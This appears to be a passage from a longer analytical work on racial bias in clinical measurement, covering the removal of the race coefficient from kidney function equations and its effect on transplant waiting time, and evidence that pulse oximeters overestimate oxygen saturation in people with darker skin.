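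Laboratory reports used to give two kidney results for one blood sample, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. In *Is the patient Black?* (Durham, 2025), Craig Merritt, who was diagnosed with kidney disease in 2000, says the second number troubled him when he learned to read these reports: "I got Black kidneys, and everybody else got white kidneys." Doctors told him only that this was how the calculation worked. Toni Eyssallenne, now a senior official in New York City's health department, remembers professors teaching that such adjustments were necessary and says students who objected failed their classes.

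Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston became the first hospital to drop the coefficient, in 2017. Several others followed after Vyas and colleagues published their article in June 2020. Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, also dropped it before any national recommendation to do so. According to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*, the change reclassified one in three of the system's Black patients.

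Healio's *NKF-ASN task force outlines challenges with GFR measurement and race* (2021) reports that many institutions had made their own decisions about race by April 2021. The man in the worked example could therefore qualify for transplant waiting time at one hospital but not at another.

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology had set up their joint task force in July 2020. It included kidney specialists, pharmacists, geneticists, statisticians, laboratory experts and patients. Over ten months they compared 26 ways of estimating GFR, some with race and some without. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues list the six criteria:

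- whether laboratories had the test and ran it to a common standard;
- how easily they could adopt the new method;
- how diverse the people behind the equation were;
- how well it agreed with measured GFR;
- what it would do to care, research and the tracking of disease in the population;
- how well it served patients.

The task force also heard testimony from patients, trainees and clinicians, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. Its final report, released on 23 September 2021, recommended the 2021 creatinine equation for general use and greater use of cystatin C together with creatinine to confirm results (American Society of Nephrology, 2021).

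Accuracy alone would not have led to this choice. The equation that combines creatinine and cystatin C was more accurate in both groups than the new creatinine equation, and the old equation had a smaller gap between the groups. But Lesley Inker, who led the work on the new equations, told Titus, a reporter for a pathologists' magazine, that the task force wanted a marker every laboratory could measure on machines that process many samples quickly. Creatinine met that requirement. The task force accepted somewhat larger errors for most patients to get an equation that every laboratory could use immediately and without race.

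The decision split the profession. In *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026), Vanessa Grubbs, a kidney specialist who supported the change, recalls "a really heated battle." Some opponents had argued that a new equation would not resolve disparities in kidney disease.

### The ban and the order to give time back

Laboratories did not have to follow the recommendation, but most quickly did. Williams reports that 30% had switched by March 2022 and that the new equation produced 70% of reported results by October. Adopters included the two big commercial chains, Labcorp and Quest, and the Veterans Administration.

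The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for all transplant hospitals, let each one use an equation with or without race until 2022. In June of that year, its board approved a new definition of GFR, in force from 27 July. The definition reads, in part: "Formulae used to calculate an eGFR must not use a race-based variable" (OPTN, 2022). The rule does not specify an equation, so a hospital could also comply by using the 2009 equation without its coefficient.

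The ban helped only future candidates, because Black patients already on the list kept the waiting-time start dates that the old equation had given them. An adult's waiting time starts at registration if their GFR is already 20 or below, when it falls to 20 if that happens later, or on the day they began regular dialysis. Patients with more waiting time generally get kidney offers sooner.

The board approved a remedy on 5 December 2022, and OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022) records that it took effect on 5 January 2023. Every transplant programme had until 3 January 2024 to search its list for eligible Black candidates and apply for waiting-time credit on their behalf. A candidate was eligible if an old result was above 20 with the coefficient and would have been 20 or below without it. The network then moved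 the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of that result.

*Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022) explains how the committees behind the order reached these terms. A patient whose estimate falls from 22 to 19 without the coefficient qualifies, but one whose estimate falls from 14 to 11 does not, because both results are below 20. The committees first planned to make the review voluntary because they expected programmes with long waiting lists to object to the work. But the most common request in the public consultation was to make it compulsory, so that a patient's credit would not depend on which hospital had listed them.

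Enforcement was lighter. Each programme had to sign a statement that it had finished its review, but did not have to submit a list of the Black candidates it had found ineligible. The committees considered asking for that list, but collecting new data would have required another consultation and delayed the credits. The network therefore cannot readily check how many patients a programme overlooked.

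### Did the credit match the loss?

The order let programmes recalculate an old result with any race-free equation, and the choice affects the size of the credit. The coefficient delayed the man in the worked example by about a year. The 2009 equation without its coefficient restores all of that time. The 2021 equation, which gives him an eGFR of 20 at a creatinine of 3.47, restores about seven months. Many programmes could submit an old report showing both results, and the credit was then based on the old equation without its coefficient. That version underestimated Black participants' GFR more than any other that Inker and colleagues tested.

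The credit could also cover delays with other causes. Suppose a Black patient's estimate would have fallen to 20 in January 2018 without the coefficient but reached it in January 2019 with the coefficient, and nobody referred the patient for a transplant until dialysis began in January 2021. The order moves the start of waiting time from 2021 to 2018, although the coefficient by itself accounts for only one of those three years. A white patient referred equally late would get no credit, and some committee members objected for this reason. Others replied that the inflated result may have caused the late referral. Nobody can know afterwards what a doctor would have done with a different number, and the committees gave patients the benefit of the doubt.

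That was reasonable for a remedy, but it means that the total credit is not a measure of the harm the coefficient did.

### Transplants after the order

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the order in a national study published in March 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports the figures most fully. The study covered 181,314 adults on the active waiting list between January 2022 and June 2025, of whom 56,344 were Black. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before a policy and compares later figures with it.

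Together, 21,119 candidates received 51,061 years of credit. The median gain was 1.7 years, but the mean was 2.4 because a few people gained much more (the largest credit was 21.2 years). When the order took effect, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), then fell by 0.10 a month. The rate for everyone else fell at the same pace, so the decline does not suggest that the order's effect was wearing off.

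For other candidates, the order brought no significant change (interval −1.8 to 0.7). HCPLive and HealthDay (2026) report the estimate as an increase of 0.6, but the midpoint of the interval is −0.55, so they probably omitted a minus sign.

An editorial published with the study took this result as proof that helping Black patients had cost nobody else a transplant. That goes too far. Credit changes the order of the queue and does not create kidneys. With a fixed supply, 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 Black candidates would mean about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 others, since there are 2.2 times as many of them:

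5.3 × 56,344 ÷ 124,970 ≈ 2.4

A loss that large lies outside the interval, so extra kidneys probably offset at least part of it. Khazanchi also cautioned Oza that more kidneys became available in the years after the order. Without the credits, other patients would probably have received more of those kidneys. Whether those patients lost anything they were entitled to depends on whether the old equation had put them too far ahead, which is the dispute about accuracy.

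The study used a single year as its "before" period, but the ban on race in new listings began halfway through that year, in July 2022. The "before" data may therefore already include some of the ban's effect.

*Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, a national transplant registry study by Lyden, Miller and colleagues, reached a similar result by a different method. It followed 166,099 candidates for 14 months on either side of the order and adjusted for age, insurance, diagnosis and time on dialysis. Transplants from deceased donors became more frequent for Black adults but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list were falling, with no apparent difference between the groups. Most candidates given waiting-time credit were still waiting for a kidney at that point, so an effect on deaths might take longer to appear.

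By June 2025, 7,484 people with credit had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Many of them would eventually have received one without the credit. At two Philadelphia hospitals, 122 of 405 credited patients had received transplants by the time Pooja Singh, who leads the kidney division there, was interviewed. Singh thought they might otherwise have waited another year or two, and avoiding that wait is a substantial benefit for someone on dialysis.

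### The patients without records

Only a minority of Black candidates got credit. Oza puts the share at 27%, and a separate national analysis by Jesse Schold, covering the first year, found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received it (Glasgow, 2026). The 21,119 credits would be 37% of the Black candidates in Khazanchi's study, so that count presumably includes people who were not on the active list. Some of the candidates without credit never had a result that the coefficient pushed above 20, and others may have had one that nobody could find.

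Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, traced what happened at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago. The transplant network had identified 274 Black candidates there for review:

| Outcome of review | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 | 39.8% |
| No qualifying laboratory record available | 104 | 38.0% |
| Removed from the list | 26 | 9.5% |
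| Already had a transplant | 26 | 9.5% |
| Died | 9 | 3.3% |

Obayemi and colleagues describe all 274 candidates as eligible, but nobody knows how many of the 104 would have qualified with complete records. Patients often have blood tests at emergency departments, family doctors and independent laboratories, and a transplant centre may not be able to see those results. Candidates without credit were more likely to have only tests from after they started dialysis. The two groups did not differ significantly in insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

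Some patients have no earlier results because they learn they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, which doctors call "crashing onto dialysis". Like the untested patients whom a model counts as healthy, they lose out because nobody tested them in time. Khazanchi worries that the policy may widen this inequity by favouring people who already had regular care. The policy also came too late for Black patients who died before reaching the list or while waiting on it. Durham found no database that records how many of those deaths the coefficient contributed to.

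Schold found that the share of candidates with credit varied between transplant centres. Two other single-centre studies that Obayemi and colleagues cite reported shares of 26% and 54.3%. Differences between patients may explain part of that spread, but some centres also searched harder, for example by contacting patients' earlier doctors.

### Referrals at Stanford

Reformers expected earlier referral to a specialist as the other main benefit. *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough* (Cusick, Chertow and colleagues, 2024) looked for earlier referrals in the records of 547,194 adults at Stanford Health Care, which began using the 2021 equation on 1 December 2021. The computer system calculated the new estimate automatically, so doctors did not have to do anything differently.

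As expected, estimated kidney function fell by 10% on average for Black patients and rose by 5% for other patients. The change moved 18% of Black patients' results to a more severe stage of kidney disease. But Black patients then had 34 referrals to a kidney specialist per 10,000 patients each quarter, compared with an estimated 38 under the old equation. They had 188 specialist visits per 10,000, compared with an estimated 189. Neither difference was statistically significant.

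The result on referrals is less conclusive than it looks because only 5% of the patients were Black, so there were only about 39 referrals of Black patients a quarter. The confidence interval for the change runs from a 43% fall to a 23% rise, so the study could have missed a useful improvement. The result for visits is more precise, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 17% rise.

There are also good reasons to expect a small effect. Most of the changes in stage (58%) were between the two mildest stages, which are divided at a GFR of 90, where a doctor would rarely refer anyone on the estimate alone. Doctors also consider protein in the urine, diabetes and blood pressure. A referral helps only if the clinic has room, and the median wait for a first appointment at Stanford rose from 32 days in 2019 to 100 in 2023, although Cusick and colleagues adjusted for this.

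### Why the threshold mattered

Patients on the transplant list can start gaining waiting time once their GFR falls to 20, regardless of a doctor's judgement. Once a programme had documented that a patient would have reached that threshold sooner without the coefficient, the patient received an earlier start date and moved up the queue, and no doctor had to reconsider a diagnosis. These patients were also already on the list, so they had got past the referral and medical assessment that stop many others.

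At Stanford, the new equation changed an estimate that doctors were free to interpret. A lower estimate led to a specialist visit only if a doctor noticed it and decided to refer the patient, and the patient then got an appointment. If the change in the estimate was small, any of these steps might not happen.

The two studies also selected different people. Patients received transplant credit only if the coefficient had moved their result across the threshold. The Stanford averages include hundreds of thousands of patients whose results were not close to any threshold. A fairer test of referrals would follow only Black patients whose estimates fell from just above 30 to just below it. If their referrals did not increase either, that would be much stronger evidence that doctors pay little attention to the change.

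### Drug doses

Many pharmacists adjust doses with an older formula, the Cockcroft–Gault equation, which the reform left in place. It estimates how much creatinine the kidneys clear each minute:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine), × 0.85 if female

In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation and a group of American pharmacy organizations called for a switch to the 2021 equation. HMP Global Learning Network's *A Race-Free eGFR Formula Could Improve Care for Patients With Kidney Disease* gives their reasons: the old formula is nearly 50 years old, its developers used data from white men, and pharmacists do not enter body weight consistently.

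The phrase "race-free" is a little misleading here, because Cockcroft–Gault has no race term. Its main problem is that its result scales with body weight. For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL, it gives 20 mL/min if he weighs 60 kg and 34 mL/min if he weighs 100 kg. If much of the extra weight is fat, which produces no creatinine, the higher figure could lead to an overdose. The 2021 equation gives 19.8 mL/min at both weights, scaled to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres. The pharmacist then adjusts for the patient's actual size, so a surface area of 2.0 square metres gives 22.9 mL/min.

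The switch would also bring the 2021 equation's racial gap into drug dosing, though adding a cystatin C test would reduce that gap for drugs with a narrow margin between too low a dose and too high a dose.

### A different course in Europe

European kidney specialists also moved away from race, but many rejected the 2021 American replacement equation. The European Renal Association's leaders advised against it, partly because European populations differ from the American one. Their position was reasonable, since in a country with few Black patients the new equation would make estimates less accurate for most people, and laboratories could avoid using race by dropping the coefficient from the older equation. Dropping it leaves other patients' results unchanged but probably underestimates some Black patients' kidney function.

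A European research group had meanwhile published its own race-free equation. Diao, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Kidney function and kidney failure prediction in a large multiethnic population*, applied it and the new American equation, which also omits race, to 1.9 million Israeli adults. Compared with the 2009 equation, the American one gave higher estimates of kidney function and the European one gave lower ones. After adjustment for age, 8.5% of adults had chronic kidney disease under the American equation and 10.8% under the European, a difference equivalent to about 44,000 people in a population of that size.

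The equations differed much less in predicting whose kidneys would fail within five years. Diao and colleagues measured this by the chance that an equation ranks a patient whose kidneys later fail as worse off than one whose kidneys do not. The European equation scored 0.846, and the best of the four scored 0.862. The best was an American equation from 2006 that included race. Adding a urine test to the other information raised the score by 0.044 on average, nearly three times the largest difference between equations.

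*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation* (Huisman, Vosters and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2009 equation, including its coefficient, with the 2021 equation in 21,617 residents of Amsterdam. In the table, kidney disease means a GFR below 60, too much protein in the urine, or both.

| Group | GFR below 60, 2009 | GFR below 60, 2021 | Kidney disease, 2009 | Kidney disease, 2021 |
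|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Surinamese | 1.3% | 2.3% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Ghanaian | 1.4% | 2.9% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| Other groups | 1.2% | 0.8% | 10.3% | 10.1% |

Huisman and colleagues conclude that the equations are interchangeable. That is reasonable for overall diagnosis in this fairly young population, where the urine test identifies most cases. But the share of Ghanaian participants with an estimated GFR below 60 doubled, which matters for any decision that depends on GFR alone. The study did not measure GFR directly, so it cannot show which equation was more accurate for these participants.

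### What made the reform possible

Much of the American reform depended on the transplant network's power to compel it. The network could order every transplant programme in the country to search its records, and it controlled the waiting time it was restoring. The task force could only recommend an equation, and nobody could order a family doctor to refer more patients.

Measured GFR let the task force see roughly what each group would lose if the coefficient were removed, before recommending its removal. It did not settle the argument, since defenders of the coefficient could point to the smaller racial gap in the old equation's errors. Developers of a pain score or a lung function equation have no comparable standard.

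The coefficient was also easy to see and undo because it was a single multiplier in a published formula. Anyone with a patient's age, sex and creatinine could work out what an old result would have been without it. Nobody could do the same for a patient whom the care-management software had passed over, because that model had no race term to remove. Patients came to need the two results printed on old laboratory reports, which had troubled Merritt, as evidence to claim their lost time. Obayemi and colleagues note accounts that some clinics have since erased those results.

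## Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. On average, it gives a higher reading for people with dark skin than for people with light skin and the same amount of oxygen, which can hide a dangerous shortage. Unlike the kidney equation, which had a race coefficient that critics could ask to have removed, the oximeter takes no input for race or skin colour, and its bias comes from that omission.

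### From light to a percentage

Nearly all the oxygen in blood travels on hemoglobin. Oxygen saturation is the share of hemoglobin that carries oxygen. Healthy people usually have a saturation above 95%, and researchers in this field commonly treat a value below 88% as dangerous. To measure it accurately, a laboratory has to analyse blood from an artery. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* (Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann, 2024) credits the idea of estimating it from the pulse to Takuo Aoyagi, a Japanese engineer who presented it in 1974.

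Hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared light than hemoglobin without it. The clip shines both through the finger, and a sensor on the other side measures how much comes out. Skin, bone and veins absorb a nearly constant amount, while the arteries absorb slightly more at each heartbeat, when they swell with blood. The oximeter separates the pulsing part of the signal from the steady part and calculates a ratio:

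R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

The more oxygen the blood carries, the lower R is. Manufacturers find the exact relationship by experiment. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers take samples of their arterial blood, and a curve fitted to the results converts each value of R into a saturation. (This calibration curve is a different thing from calibration as a measure of fairness.) Every model needs its own curve, but a common textbook approximation is a straight line:

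saturation ≈ 110 − 25 × R

An R of 0.8 then gives a reading of 90%, and an R of 0.6 gives 95%.

### How melanin shifts the reading

Engineers had good reason to think that skin colour would not affect the readings. Melanin, the pigment in skin, does not pulse. If it blocks half of the red light, it halves both the pulsing and the steady red signals, so dividing one by the other cancels its effect.

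The cancellation would be exact if the red light had a single wavelength. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) links the bias to the light sources in commercial oximeters, which emit a band of wavelengths. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in that band more strongly, so the red light that gets through dark skin has a slightly longer wavelength on average. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less of this light, so the pulsing red signal shrinks and R falls. A curve fitted mainly on light-skinned volunteers then converts the lower R into a saturation that is too high. If R falls from 0.80 to 0.74, the display shows 91.5% instead of 90%.

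This explanation also implies that the error should grow as oxygen saturation falls, because the shift then affects more oxygen-free hemoglobin. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, an experiment on live pigs, is consistent with this. In pigmented skin, the absorption of red light and the oximeter's output both changed less as the animals' saturation changed.

Refitting the curve on a more mixed group of volunteers would only divide the error differently between the groups, as with the 2021 kidney equation. But the missing variable is easier to supply here, because an instrument can measure skin darkness in seconds.

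### Laboratory studies and hospital records

The early evidence was limited and mixed. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* (Martin, Johns and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 studies, including eight laboratory studies of healthy volunteers. The first two laboratory studies reported no error related to skin tone, but four later ones found that oximeters overestimated oxygen saturation in people with dark skin. In one laboratory test of three oximeter models, the average overestimate was 0.2 points when true saturation was 90–100%, 0.9 points at 80–90%, and 2.0 points at 70–80%.

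Early clinical studies disagreed too. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists a study of 187 people in which readings were slightly less accurate in those with darker skin. In another study, of 152 patients, one brand of oximeter was more accurate in Black patients. Meanwhile, oximeters spread through hospitals, and few clinicians worried about skin colour.

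That changed in late 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues published a comparison of oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from hospital records. They looked for occult hypoxemia, dangerously low blood oxygen that the oximeter fails to show. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, reports their main result that, among patients with readings of 92–96%, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients had a true saturation below 88%.

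Two larger studies of patient records followed. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) combined five databases and used the first arterial sample from each of 87,971 hospital stays, mostly in intensive care. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022) used 30,039 paired measurements from ordinary wards in American veterans' hospitals. The last two columns of the table show how often the true saturation was below 88% despite a reassuring oximeter reading.

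| Study | Readings included | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sjoding and colleagues | 92–96% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Wong and colleagues | 88% or more | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Valbuena and colleagues | 92% or more | 19.6% | 15.6% |

The gap always goes in the same direction, but its size varies widely. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024) pooled 15 hospital studies and estimated that occult hypoxemia was 1.67 times as common in Black patients as in White patients (95% confidence interval 1.47 to 1.90).

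The high rates among veterans do not mean that oximeters miss dangerous hypoxemia in a sixth of all patients, because doctors on an ordinary ward take arterial blood mainly when they are worried about a patient. Up to ten minutes could also pass between the reading and the sample, though the racial gap was much the same when no more than two minutes had passed. Valbuena and colleagues also estimated that the worse performance in Black patients led to 573,000 additional undetected episodes in these hospitals over seven years. They assumed that errors were as common in patients without an arterial sample as in those with one, which probably makes the estimate much too high.

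The same selection could distort the racial gap. Suppose an oximeter makes equal errors in both groups, but doctors take arterial blood from Black patients only when they are very ill. More of the Black patients sampled will then have low oxygen at any given reading, for the same reason that a positive test meant different things in Paulus and Kent's two groups. This worry is realistic because Wong and colleagues found that doctors took at least one arterial sample during 5.6% of White patients' hospital encounters and 2.8% of Black patients'. The sampled patients in both groups had similar organ-failure scores, which makes selection unlikely to explain the whole gap, but records alone cannot rule that out.

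### Deaths and COVID-19 treatment

In the five databases, 20.6% of Black patients with occult hypoxemia died in hospital, compared with 14.7% of other Black patients. Among White patients, the figures were 26.1% and 15.0%. Occult hypoxemia was still associated with in-hospital death after adjustment for age, sex and organ failure.

The oximeter's errors may not have caused these deaths. Nearly everyone in the comparison group had enough oxygen, and low oxygen is itself a sign of serious illness. Patients whose low oxygen was missed might have died at the same rate if the oximeter had detected it. A fair comparison group would be patients with equally low oxygen that the oximeter did detect. Wong and colleagues left out readings below 88%, so most such patients were not in their data.

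Studies of treatment come closer to showing harm. During the pandemic, doctors used oximeter readings to decide who needed extra oxygen, a hospital bed or drugs such as dexamethasone. Parr and colleagues describe studies of COVID-19 patients that linked differences in oximeter performance to Black patients' lower chance of receiving oxygen and potentially life-saving drugs. They conclude that among patients with undetected hypoxemia, Black patients "may" receive worse treatment than White patients. They use "may" only when the evidence is of low certainty. Such harm could occur even if no doctor were biased. If a protocol starts treatment at a certain reading, a patient whose oximeter reads too high will be treated late.

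### Recorded race and measured skin

Melanin, rather than race itself, can explain an error in a pulse oximeter, but only 11 of the 44 studies in the 2024 review by Martin and colleagues measured skin tone. Those 11 studies included about 1% of the participants. None of the studies based on hospital records measured skin tone, because hospitals don't record it.

Race is a poor substitute for skin colour in correcting oximeter readings. In *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, Marlar, Knabe and colleagues (2024) studied 579 surgical patients at a Californian hospital. Research staff graded each patient's skin colour against a chart, from 0 for albinism to 10 for the darkest skin. Grades ranged from 1 to 9 among patients who identified as Black and from 1 to 6 among those who identified as White. An oximeter that subtracted a fixed amount from every Black patient's reading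 would therefore lead to some light-skinned Black patients being given oxygen they did not need, and it would do nothing for dark-skinned patients of other races.

Marlar and colleagues found no clinically significant relationship between skin colour and error, and neither did several other prospective studies. Half of the 18 prospective studies in the 2024 review reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone, which seems to seriously challenge the studies of hospital records.

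However, many of these studies could hardly have detected the problem. The largest, with 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand, included one person with dark skin. Another tested 100 critically ill patients with dark skin, but most of their saturations were above 95%, where the error is smallest. A third, with 295 emergency patients, found equal accuracy across skin tones, but the signal was unstable in 32% of people with dark skin and 11% of those with light skin. In Marlar's study, only 4% of patients had a skin grade of 6 or more, and the average saturation was 96%. Its patients came from trials sponsored by Masimo, whose technology was in the oximeters, though the readings came from routine care. Even so, the readings were on average 0.55 points too high in Black patients and 0.17 points too low in White patients. Later work suggests that this gap of 0.7 points matters.

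Prospective studies since then have been larger and have measured skin tone more carefully. One of them, EquiOx, enrolled intensive care patients in San Francisco between 2022 and 2024. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that the readings were often lower than the true saturation, but less so in patients with darker skin. Taken at face value, this means the oximeters were more accurate on dark skin. But MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance* reports that 14% of the 631 participants had dark skin, and that the lead researcher called for studies with more such patients and more cases of low saturation.

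### How a small shift hides low oxygen

A British study called EXAKT explains much of the disagreement. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five cheap fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given to COVID-19 patients for home use. They needed arterial blood for comparison, so they tested the models on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. They deliberately recruited many people with darker skin, and measured each patient's skin tone with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that analyses reflected light.

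At the same true saturation, all five oximeter models gave higher readings for dark skin than for light skin, by 0.6 to 1.5 points on average. All five also read too low when saturation was high and too high when it was low. The upward shift in dark skin therefore makes readings more accurate at high saturation and less accurate at low saturation. A study with mostly well-oxygenated patients, or one that averages over all patients, can easily show no effect of skin tone on accuracy, or even better accuracy in darker skin.

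The effect on diagnosis was large. The health service had told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Martin and colleagues counted how often the reading was above 94% even though the true saturation was 92% or lower. Depending on the oximeter model, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements for a typical patient with light skin and in 7.6% to 62.2% for a typical patient with dark skin.

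A shift of one or two points can cause many more missed warnings because so many patients are close to the threshold. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92%, and the readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the average reading is 92%, about 16% of readings will be above 94%, but if the average is 93.5%, about 40% will be. This shift is smaller than the oximeter's ordinary random error, yet it more than doubles the chance of a missed warning. It also reduces false alarms, which were less common among people with dark skin in EXAKT.

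The choice of oximeter model mattered at least as much as skin tone. The worst model missed low oxygen more often in light-skinned patients (26.9%) than the best model did in dark-skinned patients (7.6%). A health service could have protected both groups by buying better oximeters, although the best ones still had a racial gap.

EXAKT's figures may be too high for people at home, because critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which other research suggests makes the skin-tone error worse. The study also does not cover the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use. But because it starts from the true saturation and measures skin directly, differences in how ill the groups were cannot easily explain its results. It is the best evidence so far that the bias is real and matters at the thresholds people use.

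### The needle and the eye

An arterial blood sample is the reference for checking an oximeter, as measured GFR is for the kidney equations. It gives a nearly true value in every group, but it requires a needle in an artery and shows oxygen saturation at only a single moment.

Valbuena and colleagues tested whether doctors can use one blood sample to find out how far off a patient's oximeter is and then trust later readings. They studied patients who had two samples on the same day. When the first reading had agreed closely with the blood sample and the second reading was 92%, the estimated chance of occult hypoxemia was 2.7% in White patients and 12.9% in Black patients. The estimate for Black patients is very uncertain, with an interval from below zero to 29%, but it gives no assurance that one close match makes the next reading safe.

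Before oximeters, the only way to judge a patient's oxygen without drawing blood was to look at the patient. Blood without oxygen is darker and gives the skin and lips a bluish tinge called cyanosis, which people are bad at seeing. In a 1947 experiment, the American researchers Julius Comroe and Stella Botelho lowered volunteers' oxygen while observers watched for cyanosis. Most observers did not notice it until saturation had fallen to about 80%, well below the level at which a doctor would want to act.

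Cyanosis is also harder to see on dark skin, so clinicians have to check the gums, tongue or inner eyelids instead. The human baseline is therefore biased in the same direction as the oximeter. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), nonetheless includes a sample warning label that advises home users not to rely solely on the oximeter and to watch for other signs of low oxygen. The first sign listed is bluish colour in the face, lips or nails, which is a weak safeguard against the oximeter's error for a person with dark skin.

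An oximeter is almost certainly better than the eye for both groups, even if it widens the gap between them, as algorithm B did in the hospital example. Studies compare oximeters with arterial blood and rarely with a clinician's guess, so there is little direct data. But at saturations in the eighties, the oximeter's advantage over the eye is so large that more data would be unlikely to change this conclusion.

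A pulse oximeter might leave some patients worse off than having no oximeter, because its reading can displace other evidence. Without an oximeter, a doctor who sees someone struggling to breathe will probably give oxygen or take an arterial sample. If an oximeter shows 95%, the doctor may decide that the breathlessness has another cause. Martin and colleagues advise clinicians to interpret readings alongside other clinical information and to give more weight to trends than to single readings, particularly in patients with darker skin.

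Oximeters are better than a doctor who looks for blue lips, but that also settles only whether to use them at all. Hospitals today are choosing between models of oximeter, so the relevant comparison is with the fairest and most accurate model they could buy.

### Where the readings go next

Many later decisions depend on an oximeter reading. *The Silent Saboteur* notes that an oxygen saturation below 88% is one of the criteria for home oxygen in patients with chronic lung disease. A patient whose true saturation is 87% but whose oximeter shows 89% may not receive it. Small errors near the kidney transplant threshold can likewise affect what care a patient receives.

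Sleep laboratories may judge the severity of a patient's sleep apnea by counting the pauses in breathing after which the oximeter's saturation reading drops by at least 4 points. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study, led by Ali Azarbarzin, of two American cohorts. The share of breathing disturbances that met this criterion was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. A score based on the heart's response to each disturbance showed no comparable difference. It was also associated with later heart disease or death in Black participants, while the oxygen-based scores were not.

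The weaker response in the pig experiment could produce this result, since a true fall of 4 points might appear as 3. A constant error could not produce it, because if an oximeter always read 2 points too high, a fall from 95% to 91% would appear as a fall from 97% to 93%, and the laboratory would still count it. Azarbarzin says the measurements need to be accurate for everyone and does not want separate thresholds by race.

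Oximeter errors also affect severity scores. Britain's National Early Warning Score, which ward staff use to detect when a patient is getting worse, assigns 2 points for a saturation of 92–93% and 1 point for 94–95%, so a reading that is one percentage point too high can lower a patient's score. Hospitals and researchers often use the oximeter reading to calculate the SOFA organ-failure score when they have no arterial sample. Wong and colleagues found that Black patients with occult hypoxemia had a slightly lower average SOFA score than other Black patients when the arterial sample was taken (5.0 against 5.3), but a higher one a day later (8.2 against 7.3).

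Whether the error harms or helps a patient with dark skin depends on how a hospital uses the SOFA score. On a ward, a score that is too low delays attention. Under the pandemic plans that gave patients with lower scores priority for intensive care, the same error would have helped the patient.

AI models also learn from these records. About half of the data in the five-database study came from the Boston MIMIC records and eICU, a similar collection covering 208 hospitals. Suppose a developer uses them to train a model that predicts which patients will die, with oximeter readings among the inputs. Because death is a reliable label, the model may learn that a reading of 95% is less reassuring in a Black patient, provided it has race as an input or can infer it. Race would then partly correct for the oximeter's errors, much as it did for unreliable family histories in the colorectal cancer model.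 The developer would likewise have to refit the model if the hospital bought better oximeters.

A model trained to predict the oximeter reading itself is harder to correct, because its label is biased and adding race as an input cannot help. Its developer would need arterial samples to notice the error and a measure of skin tone to correct it properly. Datasets that link measured skin tone to clinical records, such as *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial*, are only beginning to appear.

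### Why the old tests missed the problem

In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers test a new oximeter on at least ten healthy people. According to Marlar and colleagues, at least two of the volunteers, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin. FDA guidance is not binding, so manufacturers did not have to follow it. The international standard that many manufacturers follow requires ten people and contains nothing about skin tone.

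Two volunteers are too few to reveal a bias of one or two points, and the pass mark would have hidden a much larger one. Regulators judged accuracy by a single figure that combines random error with systematic error:

overall error = √(random error² + average of the squared biases)

The guidance limited overall error to about 3 points. Suppose an oximeter has a random error of 2 points, and its readings are right on average for eight light-skinned volunteers but 4 points too high on average for two dark-skinned ones. Its overall error is √(4 + 0.2 × 16) ≈ 2.7 points, so it passes. A manufacturer could comply fully with the guidance and sell an oximeter that regularly showed 90% in dark-skinned people whose true saturation was 86%.

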